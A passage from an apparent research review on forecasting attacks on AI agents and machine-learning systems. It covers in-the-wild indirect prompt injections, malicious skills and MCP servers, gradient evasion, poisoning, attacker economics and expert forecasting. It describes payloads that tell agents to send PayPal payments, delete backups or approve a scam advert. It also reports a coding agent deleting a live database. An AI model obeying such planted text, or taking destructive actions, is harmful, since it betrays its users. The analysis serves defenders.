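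The study also suggests slower growth than Google's 32% rise in three months. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Even if no injections were removed in the meantime, the number of affected pages could have grown by at most about 70% in the year to October 2025. A 32% rise every three months would triple the number in a year. Both results may be right, since Google counted only malicious injections and looked at a later period. But extending Google's figure to a full year would mean relying on two data points and an unpublished count.

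### Payloads reported by security companies

Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Ox Security all sell protection against attacks of this kind, and they choose which findings to publish. Their figures are therefore more useful for showing that an attack exists than for showing how common it is.

Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* in the same week as Google's report. It describes text from ten live websites. The most alarming example gives an agent complete directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another leads to a donation link, a third is an instruction to delete what seem to be backup files, and a fourth is a request for a secret key to an online service.

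Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* calls several of the others fairly innocuous. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to insert the word "cows" repeatedly in summaries. Even the request for a secret key mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition, so its author may have been setting a puzzle.

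People who put prompt injections on websites seem to copy wording they have read about, whatever they want it for. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the total, including many that site owners used to protect their own content. Sewani takes the reuse of the same wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but these data suggest that copying is a simpler explanation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

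The best evidence of a serious attacker comes from *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42. It describes a page, first reported in December 2025, that sold "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammer hid instructions on the page for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. The scammer had an obvious financial motive and was patient enough to write 24 injections, using invisible characters, several languages and text that appeared only after the page had loaded, and to number the layers in the page's code.

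It is unknown whether the trick worked, and Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed advertisement checker. Unit 42 rates the severity of the injections it finds by the attacker's goal, because defenders rarely see which ones succeed. A hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if no agent has ever obeyed it.

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on agents. This is a better warning sign than another prank on a web page, because people who build tools expect to use or sell them. The report does not show how many criminals have the tools or whether anyone has lost money.

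### Malicious tools and skills

An attacker can also publish a malicious skill for agents to install. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the marketplace ClawHub and found at least one critical security problem in 534 of them, or 13.4%. Its reviewers confirmed malicious instructions in 76, or 1.9% of those scanned. The other critical problems may be careless design, so counting all 534 skills as attacks could overstate the number sevenfold. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes scanners that look for malicious and vulnerable behaviour together, using eight categories of threat drawn from real skills.

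These cases confirm that attackers do publish malicious add-ons like those in the AgentWorm experiments, but not how many agents installed them.

Ox Security looked at a much larger collection, 542,207 open-source components, between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the company compared attacks that use instructions with attacks that run code during installation or loading.

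| Share of flagged components | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or loading | 16% | 0% |

Instructions to send data out appeared in 44% of the skills. A scan for code that runs on installation would have caught few if any of the flagged skills. Comparing versions would also miss many of the servers, since 82% were already malicious in the first version that Ox saw.

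These are shares of the components that Ox had flagged as suspicious, and the published figures do not include the number flagged. If Ox flagged 50 servers, 22% is 11, and if it flagged 5,000, 22% is 1,100. The figures therefore describe how attackers build malicious tools but not how many of these tools exist.

Lists of named incidents need similar care. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarises a paper by the security company Noma, which links risky combinations of abilities to five incidents it calls real. There is good evidence that one of the five was an attack in use. Somebody proposed a malicious change to Amazon's Q coding extension that told the assistant to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. In another, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, but no attacker was involved. The article names no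 victim for the other three, ContextCrush, ForcedLeak and DockerDash.

### The dispute over gradients

Researchers had argued about the gap between possible and actual attacks long before agents existed. Much of that argument concerned evasion with gradients. The gradient of the loss shows, for each part of an input, whether increasing it or decreasing it would make the model's answer worse. In the simplest method, the attacker computes

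x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

and so moves every feature by a small amount ε in the harmful direction. This is efficient, but it requires the model's parameters or a good substitute for them.

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2023 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, answered this research by arguing from three cases that attackers beat learning systems with simple tactics. The first case was Facebook, where the learned model is only part of the several layers of defence an attacker has to get past. The second was a competition in evading learned detectors. The third was a set of phishing pages that a commercial detector had difficulty classifying. The people who made the pages had used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted researchers to state the resources an attack requires and to compare it with easier ways of reaching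 the same goal. They did not claim that learning systems are safe.

Research on intrusion detection illustrates their complaint. An intrusion detector watches a network's traffic for signs of an attack. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) attacked about 2,200 versions of such a detector with three gradient methods, assuming the attacker knows its parameters. They acknowledge that this assumption is "highly unrealistic", because a detector sits inside the network and outsiders cannot query it. They also let the attacker directly change the numbers that summarise the traffic, whereas a real intruder has to send traffic that produces those numbers and still carries out the attack.

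Researchers defend the assumption of a highly knowledgeable attacker as a worst case, but it covers only weaker attackers who use the same method. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password knows less than the attacker in the experiments but may produce traffic that looks entirely normal, and resistance to gradient-based attacks would not help against that intruder.

Attackers sometimes have the access they need, and the best example is Gmail's malware detection. Gmail sends each suspicious attachment to a scanner that specialises in its file type, and a model called Magika helps identify the type. Google had also released Magika to the public. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) guessed that Gmail used the same parameters as the public version and confirmed it by sending test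 files. Anyone could therefore compute gradients for this part of Gmail's malware detection on their own computer.

Researchers got Magika, the model Gmail uses to identify file types, to misidentify malicious files in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of each file. Such an error could send a document to a scanner meant for programs. The 90% applies only to Magika, and a file still had to get past simpler checks, but the researchers worked with Gmail's staff to show that some of these files passed the whole system. Google has since installed a defended version that depends on keeping part of the design secret. Even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against that version only 20% of the time.

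The claim in Apruzzese and colleagues' title, that real attackers don't compute gradients, has still held up rather well. Researchers carried out the Gmail attack with permission, and they write that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients to do harm. Recent attacks on language models also fit the pattern. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 99% order the model to do a different task, and Unit 42 mostly saw pleas and false claims of authority. The Gmail study does change the argument that attackers lack the access they need. A company that releases a model and uses the same parameters in its own defences removes the main obstacle to a gradient attack, and forecasters can check for that in advance.

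### When an attack pays

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues give the usual explanation for workable attacks that are not seen in use, which is that they are rarely the easiest way for attackers to get what they want. Work on the economics of security makes this more precise. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm despite their many insecure habits. They argued that an attack on large numbers of people must be profitable on average, so it is not enough for it to work on some of them. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

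A simple formula captures this. Let N be the number of targets, s the success rate, V the value of one success, c the cost per target and F the fixed cost of developing the attack. Then

profit = N(sV − c) − F

and the attacker breaks even at N = F / (sV − c).

Suppose an attack on email assistants costs $50,000 to develop. It succeeds against 0.1% of targets, each success is worth $20, and each target costs one cent to reach. The average target brings in two cents and costs one, so the attacker needs 5 million targets to recover the $50,000. Researchers could easily demonstrate the attack in a laboratory, but an attacker who can reach only a million assistants would lose $40,000. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result depends on them.

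| Change | Gain per target | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 cent | 5,000,000 |
| Fixed cost falls to $5,000 | 1 cent | 500,000 |
| A success is worth $200 | 19 cents | 263,000 |
| Both of these | 19 cents | 26,000 |
| Success rate falls to 0.05% | Nothing | No number is enough |

The last row matters most to defenders. If sV is no larger than c, attacking more targets cannot recover the development cost, however small it was. The attack can therefore be profitable only if its success rate exceeds c/V, which is 0.05% in the example. A defence that cuts the success rate from 0.1% to 0.05% leaves this attacker with no financial reason to attack, even though the attack still works once in 2,000 attempts.

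Breaking even is also not enough if the criminal already has another source of income. Suppose a spammer's existing scam earns one cent per target and needs no further development. A new attack that earns 1.5 cents on the same targets adds only half a cent per target, so the spammer needs 10 million targets to recover $50,000. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Luca Allodi and colleagues, presents a full model of this behaviour. It predicts that mass attackers will generally use one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Records of about two million attacks on ordinary software supported all three predictions.

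If the same holds for learning systems, a new class of attack may stay unused for years and then spread quickly after a defender blocks the old one. In the example, a filter that cut the old scam's earnings to zero would reduce the break-even point for the new attack from 10 million targets to about 3.3 million. Forecasters should therefore watch how profitable existing scams are as well as what researchers have discovered. A better defence against one attack can also bring forward the next, although the attacker still earns less than before if the new attack's earnings have to cover the cost of developing it.

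### Agents that pay, and cheaper attacks

Agents change the formula mainly by raising V, the value of a successful attack to the attacker. Making an assistant that only summarises pages recommend a shop is worth little, but hijacking one that can make payments may be worth hundreds or thousands of dollars. At $200 per success, the minimum success rate in the example falls from 0.05% to 0.005%, and at $5,000 it falls to 0.0002%, or one in 500,000. Defences have to improve in the same proportion to keep the attack unprofitable. A vendor can offset some of the increase in V by limiting what the agent may spend without approval.

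AI also reduces F when it writes the attack for the criminal. Published research and a market in tools can reduce F too. Suppose the developer of the $50,000 attack sells it to 100 criminals for $500 each. Each buyer then breaks even at 50,000 targets, and the developer recovers the $50,000 without attacking anyone. Underhill's report of criminal tooling would therefore matter if the tools prove to be for sale.

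Google expects both changes. It argues that indirect prompt injection used to be difficult and that hijacked systems often failed to carry out the attacker's task. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and criminals are beginning to automate their own work. Google therefore forecasts that attacks will soon grow in number and sophistication. The reasoning is sound, but the scan gives no values for V, F or s, so it cannot show how close criminals are to breaking even. A fall in s could also cancel a rise in V, and the newest models resist injections much better than those of a year earlier, at least in their developers' tests.

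For injections on web pages, c is close to zero, because agents come to the page by themselves. Whoever wrote the PayPal text probably spent an hour on it and would make $5,000 from a single success. Neither c nor the time spent writing can explain why such pages are rare. A likelier reason is that few agents with access to money visit an obscure page, and most of those ask before they pay. PayPal can also trace a payment and sometimes reverse it. If these are the reasons, the number of agents that pay without asking would be a better warning sign than the number of malicious pages.

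The formula also fits the scans because most of the people who planted injections already owned the website, so adding a line cost them almost nothing. They wanted amusement, attention or fewer scrapers, and didn't need to make a profit. Spies don't need to make one either. A government that wants one ministry's correspondence may spend $50,000 on a single target, and anyone who assumed mass-market economics would wrongly predict that it won't.

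### Attacks that observers miss

A scan can find an attack only if the attack is somewhere the scan covers and resembles a known attack. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and private email. Private email is the only way into the firm's email assistant, so the assistant could receive a hundred injections a day without affecting any of the figures above. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a website can also show a malicious page to agents and a harmless one to the archive's crawler.

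The searches for known phrases have a more awkward bias, because they can miss a larger share of sophisticated attacks than of crude ones. Suppose the web contains 1,000 crude injections and 100 sophisticated ones, and a search finds 90% of the crude ones but only 10% of the sophisticated ones. It will find 900 crude injections and 10 sophisticated ones, so sophisticated attacks will seem to make up about 1% of the total when their true share is about 9%. Google's failure to find many advanced attacks is therefore weaker evidence that they are rare than it seems, because a skilled attacker would avoid the phrases in the search. Agent data injection, for example, contains no command and might match none of them. Khodayari and colleagues add that they could miss injections in other languages or in disguised wording.

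False matches are easier to correct. Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of their 31,206 matches after checking them. A search like theirs could match even Unit 42's article, because it opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

Successful attacks may also go unnoticed because it is hard to tell what caused an agent's action. Noma's researchers explain that a company can see when its agent loads a skill but can often only guess whether a particular instruction in it caused a later action. If the agent sends a file to the wrong address, the log looks much the same whether the cause was an attack or an honest mistake, so the company may record an error and never suspect an attack. Companies that do discover an attack may prefer to keep it quiet, especially if it involves customers' data.

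These gaps make a low count hard to interpret, but they don't make every estimate plausible. Large-scale theft leaves traces, such as missing money and customer complaints, that people can notice without recognising the injection. Observers are more likely to have missed many failed attempts and some quiet thefts than thousands of emptied accounts.

Companies that run agents could reduce the uncertainty, because they can see both the text an agent reads and what it does next. The provider of an email assistant could search a random sample of its traffic for injections, have people read some of the messages that match no known phrase, and then check which injections the assistant followed. Dividing the number of confirmed attempts by the number of assistants in the sample would estimate how often attackers try, and the share of injections followed would estimate s. If the provider published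 both figures every three months, with the underlying counts, forecasters could see whether attacks on agents were becoming profitable before the losses appeared.

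## Expert surveys, workshops and forecasts

Until companies publish such figures, forecasters have to fill many gaps with expert judgement, which researchers collect through workshops, surveys and panels. These exercises may produce a list of themes, a ranking of projects, a description of current practice or a probability. Few produce a forecast that can be scored properly, which requires a probability for a clearly defined event by a certain date.

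### Thirty experts in Valencia

Horizon scanning is a structured exercise in which experts list and sort possible future threats. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on one held at the Universitat Politècnica de València from 11 to 13 March 2026. Thirty experts from universities, companies and governments worked in three groups with fixed membership.

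On the first day, participants imagined concrete future uses of agents and the security and privacy problems these might bring. On the second day, they discussed the obstacles to solving those problems, and on the third, they proposed research and policy. In each session, they wrote down their own ideas, clustered them in groups of four or five, and then merged the clusters. Facilitators combined the three groups' results and used the summary to start the next day's session.

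The exercise produced four broad themes: responsibility, consent, human oversight and recovery from failure. The threats to security that the paper describes under these themes include:

- an attacker who tampers with an agent's memory to distort its later behaviour;
- a user who persuades an agent with broad privileges to fetch data the user has no right to see, a case of the confused deputy;
- one hijacked or faulty agent that causes failures in others;
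- an attacker who jailbreaks the part of an agent that monitors its own conduct;
- a scammer who learns from a pet-care assistant's delivery schedule that a home is empty.

The paper also names prompt injection as an emerging threat. OWASP's December 2025 list already included prompt injection, memory poisoning and cascading failures, so these could have been identified without the workshop. The pet-care example is less familiar and probably came from the first day's question about concrete uses. Such a question can lead people to a threat that no list of components would suggest.

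Jenkins and colleagues give no votes or probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether one participant or 25 worried about memory, or whether any expected an attack within a year. All the participants had also seen the same opening presentation, which used OpenClaw as its example. Afterwards, a language model helped to summarise the moderators' notes and group similar themes, which could have obscured an unusual idea that only one person raised. The organisers of another workshop could show each group a different example and check which threats every group still raised.

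### Scores for a research agenda

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) went further in *AI Security Priorities* and quantified their experts' opinions. Their agenda comes mainly from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and RAND, a US research organisation. It draws on more than 20 experts. Five gave interviews, which helped the researchers list 60 possible projects. Fourteen attended a workshop, where they added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Another seven estimated the effort each project would take.

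The researchers converted the five importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide, and averaged them. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides the credit equally among a new project and the efforts already under way. The table lists the projects closest to security testing and agents, with their ranks in the two published top-ten lists.

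| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 (3rd) | 0.03 |
| Audits of AI companies and systems | 36.83 (7th) | 1.74 |
| Risk management for agents | 33.14 (10th) | 0.84 (4th) |
| Threat models of an AI that attacks its own host | 29.13 | 0.65 (5th) |
| Specifications for top-tier security testing | 18.00 | 1.27 (2nd) |

Audits had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but the published list leaves them out because they already appear under importance. That moved the testing specifications from third place to second.

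The rankings are fragile because a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first for importance, with an average of 46.89. With at most 14 raters, that average can only come from nine ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2. If one of the four 5s had been a 4, the average would have been 36.89 and the strategy would have come sixth.

Irregular also has a commercial interest in the results, which the paper discloses in detail. The company sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments, its researchers helped to design the method, and two of the authors are co-founders with equity in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method favoured these interests. Workshop participants rated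 a government strategy as most important, which is somewhat reassuring because neither company sells one. However, two of the three most cost-effective projects would expand Irregular's market. The researchers could have published the ratings both with and without the scores of participants who sell such services.

Even a neutral ranking would be little help in predicting attacks, because the experts rated work that defenders could do. A project can rank highly because it is cheap and nobody else is doing it.

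### The access attackers have in practice

Practitioners can help forecasters more by reporting how much access outsiders have to their systems. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They compared the answers with the access that research papers assumed attackers had.

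Poisoning research assumed that attackers had much more access to training data than most practitioners reported. Of 16 papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Only 6.6% of practitioners said outsiders had access to their training data. Outsiders could sometimes gain access indirectly, because many firms got some of their data from public sources and 48% fine-tuned models made by someone else. Later research has moved closer to these conditions. Souly and colleagues, for example, used 250 poisoned documents.

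The next table compares the number of queries that attacks needed with the number that practitioners allowed. About 19% of practitioners did not answer.

| Queries | Evasion papers | Model-extraction papers | Practitioners who set this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 37% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 5% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 10 | 1% |
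| No limit | – | – | 16% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic, although all six kinds of attack they considered are possible in practice. Comparing the table row by row exaggerates the gap, since an attack that needs 50,000 queries also works on a system with no limit. About 29% of practitioners allow enough queries for an attack that needs 100, and about 17% allow enough for one that needs 100,000.

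These figures are now dated. They are also self-reported, come mostly from Europe and North America, and have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The survey excluded people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it would probably have missed a firm that runs its email assistant on a bought-in model.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 people in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. It covers how they use language models in their work and what risks they see, so it does not replace the 2023 figures on access. A new survey about agents could help estimate the number of exposed systems by covering who can write to the material an agent reads, whether the agent saves that material, and what the agent can do without approval.

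### Probabilities without a clear event

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the other experts' answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run in late 2025 with 272 experts and covering 24 risks. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

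The study is of limited use for predicting attacks on machine-learning systems. None of the five risks the experts rated most severe is specifically about such attacks, and the cyberattack category is about people using AI as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are countable, but it could also mean civilisation-scale damage to democratic norms, and in 2030 the same experts might disagree about whether that had happened.

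In an assessment of the period to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the growing use of AI in the country's technology "almost certainly" gives attackers more to exploit. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes a further judgement that attackers "will almost certainly exploit" AI connected to company systems, using methods that include direct and indirect prompt injection. In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC explained that terms like "almost certainly" each correspond to a range of probabilities.

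The NCSC's forecast has a probability and a rough date, but no threshold for how serious or widespread the attacks must be, so a single clumsy injection against one company might make it true. Google's forecast that prompt injections will soon grow in number and sophistication lacks both a threshold and a probability.

### Turning "agent attacks will grow" into a question

To make such a claim scorable, a forecaster has to specify an event, a threshold, a source that will settle the matter, a date and a probability. "Agent attacks will grow" could become either of these questions, with invented probabilities:

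| | Attempts | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Websites carry hidden text that tries to make AI systems reveal secrets | A firm loses money because its agent followed planted text |
| Threshold | At least 20 hosts, up from 10 | One loss of at least $1 million |
| Source | A repeat of Khodayari and colleagues' search with the same phrases and coverage | A public statement by the firm, a court or a national cyber agency |
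| Date | The October 2027 edition of the web archive | 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 60% | 20% |

The two questions could easily have different answers, because a hobbyist with ten websites could settle the first alone, and a careful thief could settle the second without leaving any trace on the public web. The first also needs a rule, such as cancelling the question, in case nobody repeats the search.

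The choice of source also changes the probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that such a theft will occur by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that, if it does, somebody will report it publicly by then. The forecaster should then give a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, for a question that counts only publicly reported thefts. Anyone who reads that 20% as the chance of the theft itself will underestimate it by half.

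### Working out a Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. For N questions, it is

B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose someone answers the two questions above and two more, with these outcomes:

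| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty hosts with attempts to steal secrets | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A reported loss of $1 million | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Ten new techniques in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A vendor withdraws an agent feature after an attack | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

The errors add up to 0.90, so the score is 0.90 / 4 = 0.225, barely better than saying 50% every time. Four questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the calculation shows how much one surprise can worsen the score.

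The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q. A security company that believes the probability is 30% but announces 80% to get attention should expect its score to be worse by 0.25 per question.

Forecasts of rare attacks are harder to score. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of appearing in the next year. A forecaster who says 5% has an expected squared error of 0.0475, and one who says "never" has 0.05. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 300 independent questions. A logarithmic score, which is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates the two faster, because "never" receives an infinite penalty the first time it is wrong.

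Neither score helps with an attack class that nobody has thought of, because nobody can write a question about it. A forecaster could instead ask whether, by a certain date, ATLAS will add an attack that was used in a real incident and whose entry point is missing from today's catalogue. Judges would have to decide what counts as a new entry point, so they should agree on a definition and examples before the forecasts come in.

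### When experts make the same mistake

Averaging many experts' answers helps most when their errors are independent. If the errors of any two of n equally accurate experts have correlation ρ, the average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, 30 experts are worth about 3.1 independent ones, and 272 are worth about 3.3. The 0.3 is invented, but security researchers read many of the same papers and incident reports, so some correlation is very likely. A Delphi study can correct misunderstandings by showing experts one another's reasons, but this may also make their remaining errors more alike.

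Some researchers now use language models as panel members, which could make this problem worse if the models have learned from the same texts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

Recent headlines can push a whole panel in one direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, framing and participant selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It also reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. Such a shift may be a sensible response to new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can see when individual members change their minds. Researchers studying attacks could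 question a panel before and after a well-publicised incident. If a prompt-injection theft also raised the panel's estimates for unrelated attacks, such as membership inference, the headlines would be the likely reason.

Experts may also know little about how attackers choose their methods. Gekker and colleagues selected their workshop participants for experience in policy, national security, cybersecurity or AI development, none of which requires having attacked a system. Criminals are unlikely to join a panel, but people who enter competitions to hijack agents might. Before the next competition, its organisers could ask the entrants, a group of academics and a group of security vendors to predict the success rate against each model. The results would be available within weeks, and comparing the three groups' Brier scores on questions such as "Will more than 5% of attempts succeed?" would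 show whether experience of attacking improves forecasts of attacks.

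## Past predictions compared with what happened

Researchers can already check older predictions about attacks on learning systems, though forecasts about agents will take years to check. A fair check compares the threat model behind a prediction with the actual attack and measures how long the attack took to appear. It also compares how the predicted and actual attacks work, because they can share a name but work differently.

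| Attack class | Early description | Access the attacker needs | Best early candidate for real use | Delay | Same form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2006 | Influence over some training data | Campaigns against Gmail's filter, late 2017 to early 2018 | Over 11 years | Yes |
| Evasion by tiny changes | 2013 | The model or a good copy, and control of the input | None | – | Attackers make larger changes |
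| Model extraction | 2016 | Queries | Companies' complaints in 2026 | About 10 years | Partly |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2023 | A page or message that the model reads | A scam page reported in December 2025 | Under 3 years | Yes |

The delay between a prediction and the first real attack depends on what counts as an attack. Khodayari and colleagues' archive search implies that websites already contained prompt injections in October 2024, but many site owners had planted them to keep scrapers away. The scam page's creator had a clear criminal motive, although nobody knows whether the page ever fooled an advertisement checker.

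### Poisoning from 2006 to Gmail

Barreno and colleagues described poisoning in 2006, using the example of a network intrusion detector. An attacker might train the detector to permit one particular intrusion, or cause so many errors that its operators switch it off. They also warned that a system that keeps learning while in use could be easier to mis-train, and that a gradual attack might be hard to detect. They gave no date or probability for such attacks. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues followed this with an attack on the SpamBayes spam filter.

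People often cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as the first real case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post offensive messages. Dark Reading's *Machine Learning in 2022* lists Tay among actual attacks on machine learning, along with attempts to poison VirusTotal, a shared antivirus service.

It is less certain that Tay was poisoned. According to PCWorld, Microsoft's apology did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated what they typed next and added it to its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated users' words, nobody corrupted its training, and the attack was closer to what people now call direct prompt injection. If Tay later reused those words with other users, the case fits the 2006 warning about systems that keep learning.

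The Gmail campaigns are a better match, because the attackers wanted their own malicious mail to get through, as the attacker of 2006 wanted the detector to permit an intrusion. A defender would have been ready for them after preparing for every kind of poisoning in the 2006 scheme, but not after preparing only for the SpamBayes attack, which blocked legitimate mail. Google's Elie Bursztein reported that the campaigns took place between late November 2017 and early 2018, not around 2016 as people sometimes say, so a defender who prepared in 2006 would have waited more than eleven years for them.

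### Small changes and the dispute over realism

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. Many papers on defences followed, and many of them presented the effect as a security threat. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty papers that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only by a small, measured amount.

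Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to obey these rules. They sorted possible attackers by what limits them:

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so that nobody could notice | None found |
| Preserve the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match without permission |
| Produce something that looks genuine | Disguising a banned person to get past cameras and guards |
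| Deliver some content or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen. Their viewers put up with this, so the pirates don't need subtler changes, even though those might stay undetected for longer.

They found that the most common motivating example in defence papers was a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. An attacker can instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs down.

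The other examples had similar problems. Malware authors can rewrite their whole program as long as it still does its job, so they have no reason to limit themselves to a few small changes. Someone impersonating an employee at a guarded entrance would do better with a good prosthetic mask, which fools the guard too, than with special glasses that fool only the camera. A driver who alters a number plate to make a traffic camera misread it could still be caught when a person reviews the photograph, while a spray that overexposes the plate would also defeat the reviewer. Cheque fraud already works without attacking machine learning, and a bank would probably reverse a payment sooner if the amount did not match the photographed cheque.

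The standard rules also measured changes to a picture in a way that poorly matched how different it looked. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but usually counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits by altering only the background, so that each digit stayed readable. The defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the picture was also an effective attack, and typically took about six queries.

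Some defences help an attacker who submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes for any mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. In later experiments by Kang and colleagues, training against pixel changes of up to 16 raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 13.3% to 25.5%.

### Replies to the critique

In the paper itself, co-author Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to establish the study of small changes, disagreed with assuming that a defence reduces security if it adds ordinary errors. He argued that it also matters how easily an attacker can find errors, repeat them and reuse them against other models, so a developer should estimate how often attackers will be present.

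Suppose a defence raises the ordinary error rate from a to a′ and lowers the error rate under attack from b to b′. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, the defence reduces total errors when

q > (a′ − a) / [(a′ − a) + (b − b′)]

If a defence raises the ordinary error rate from 5% to 8% and lowers the error rate under attack from 95% to 45%, it reduces total errors once attackers supply more than 3/53 of the inputs, or 5.7%. In a published comparison that Goodfellow cites, the break-even point was 7.1%. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not for a car, but it reduces the argument about realism to how often attacks occur.

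Goodfellow also defended the work as basic research that might later help security. Research since then gives this some support. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke defences for language models with methods that included a gradient search derived from the attacks on image classifiers.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) supported the critique with evidence from their attacks on machine-learning systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. Evtimov had worked on the altered stop signs that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. His team concluded that the usual small-change attacks were not a significant concern for such products, and that much simpler attacks were more likely "and just as hard to defend against".

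Researchers who played the attacker found that many weaknesses came from the code that combined several models' outputs. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model had to work on data it was never meant to handle. Altered physical objects were unreliable on video, because an object that fooled the model in one frame often failed in the next. These attackers were researchers, so the evidence helps in judging which attacks are likely but does not show how many real ones have occurred.

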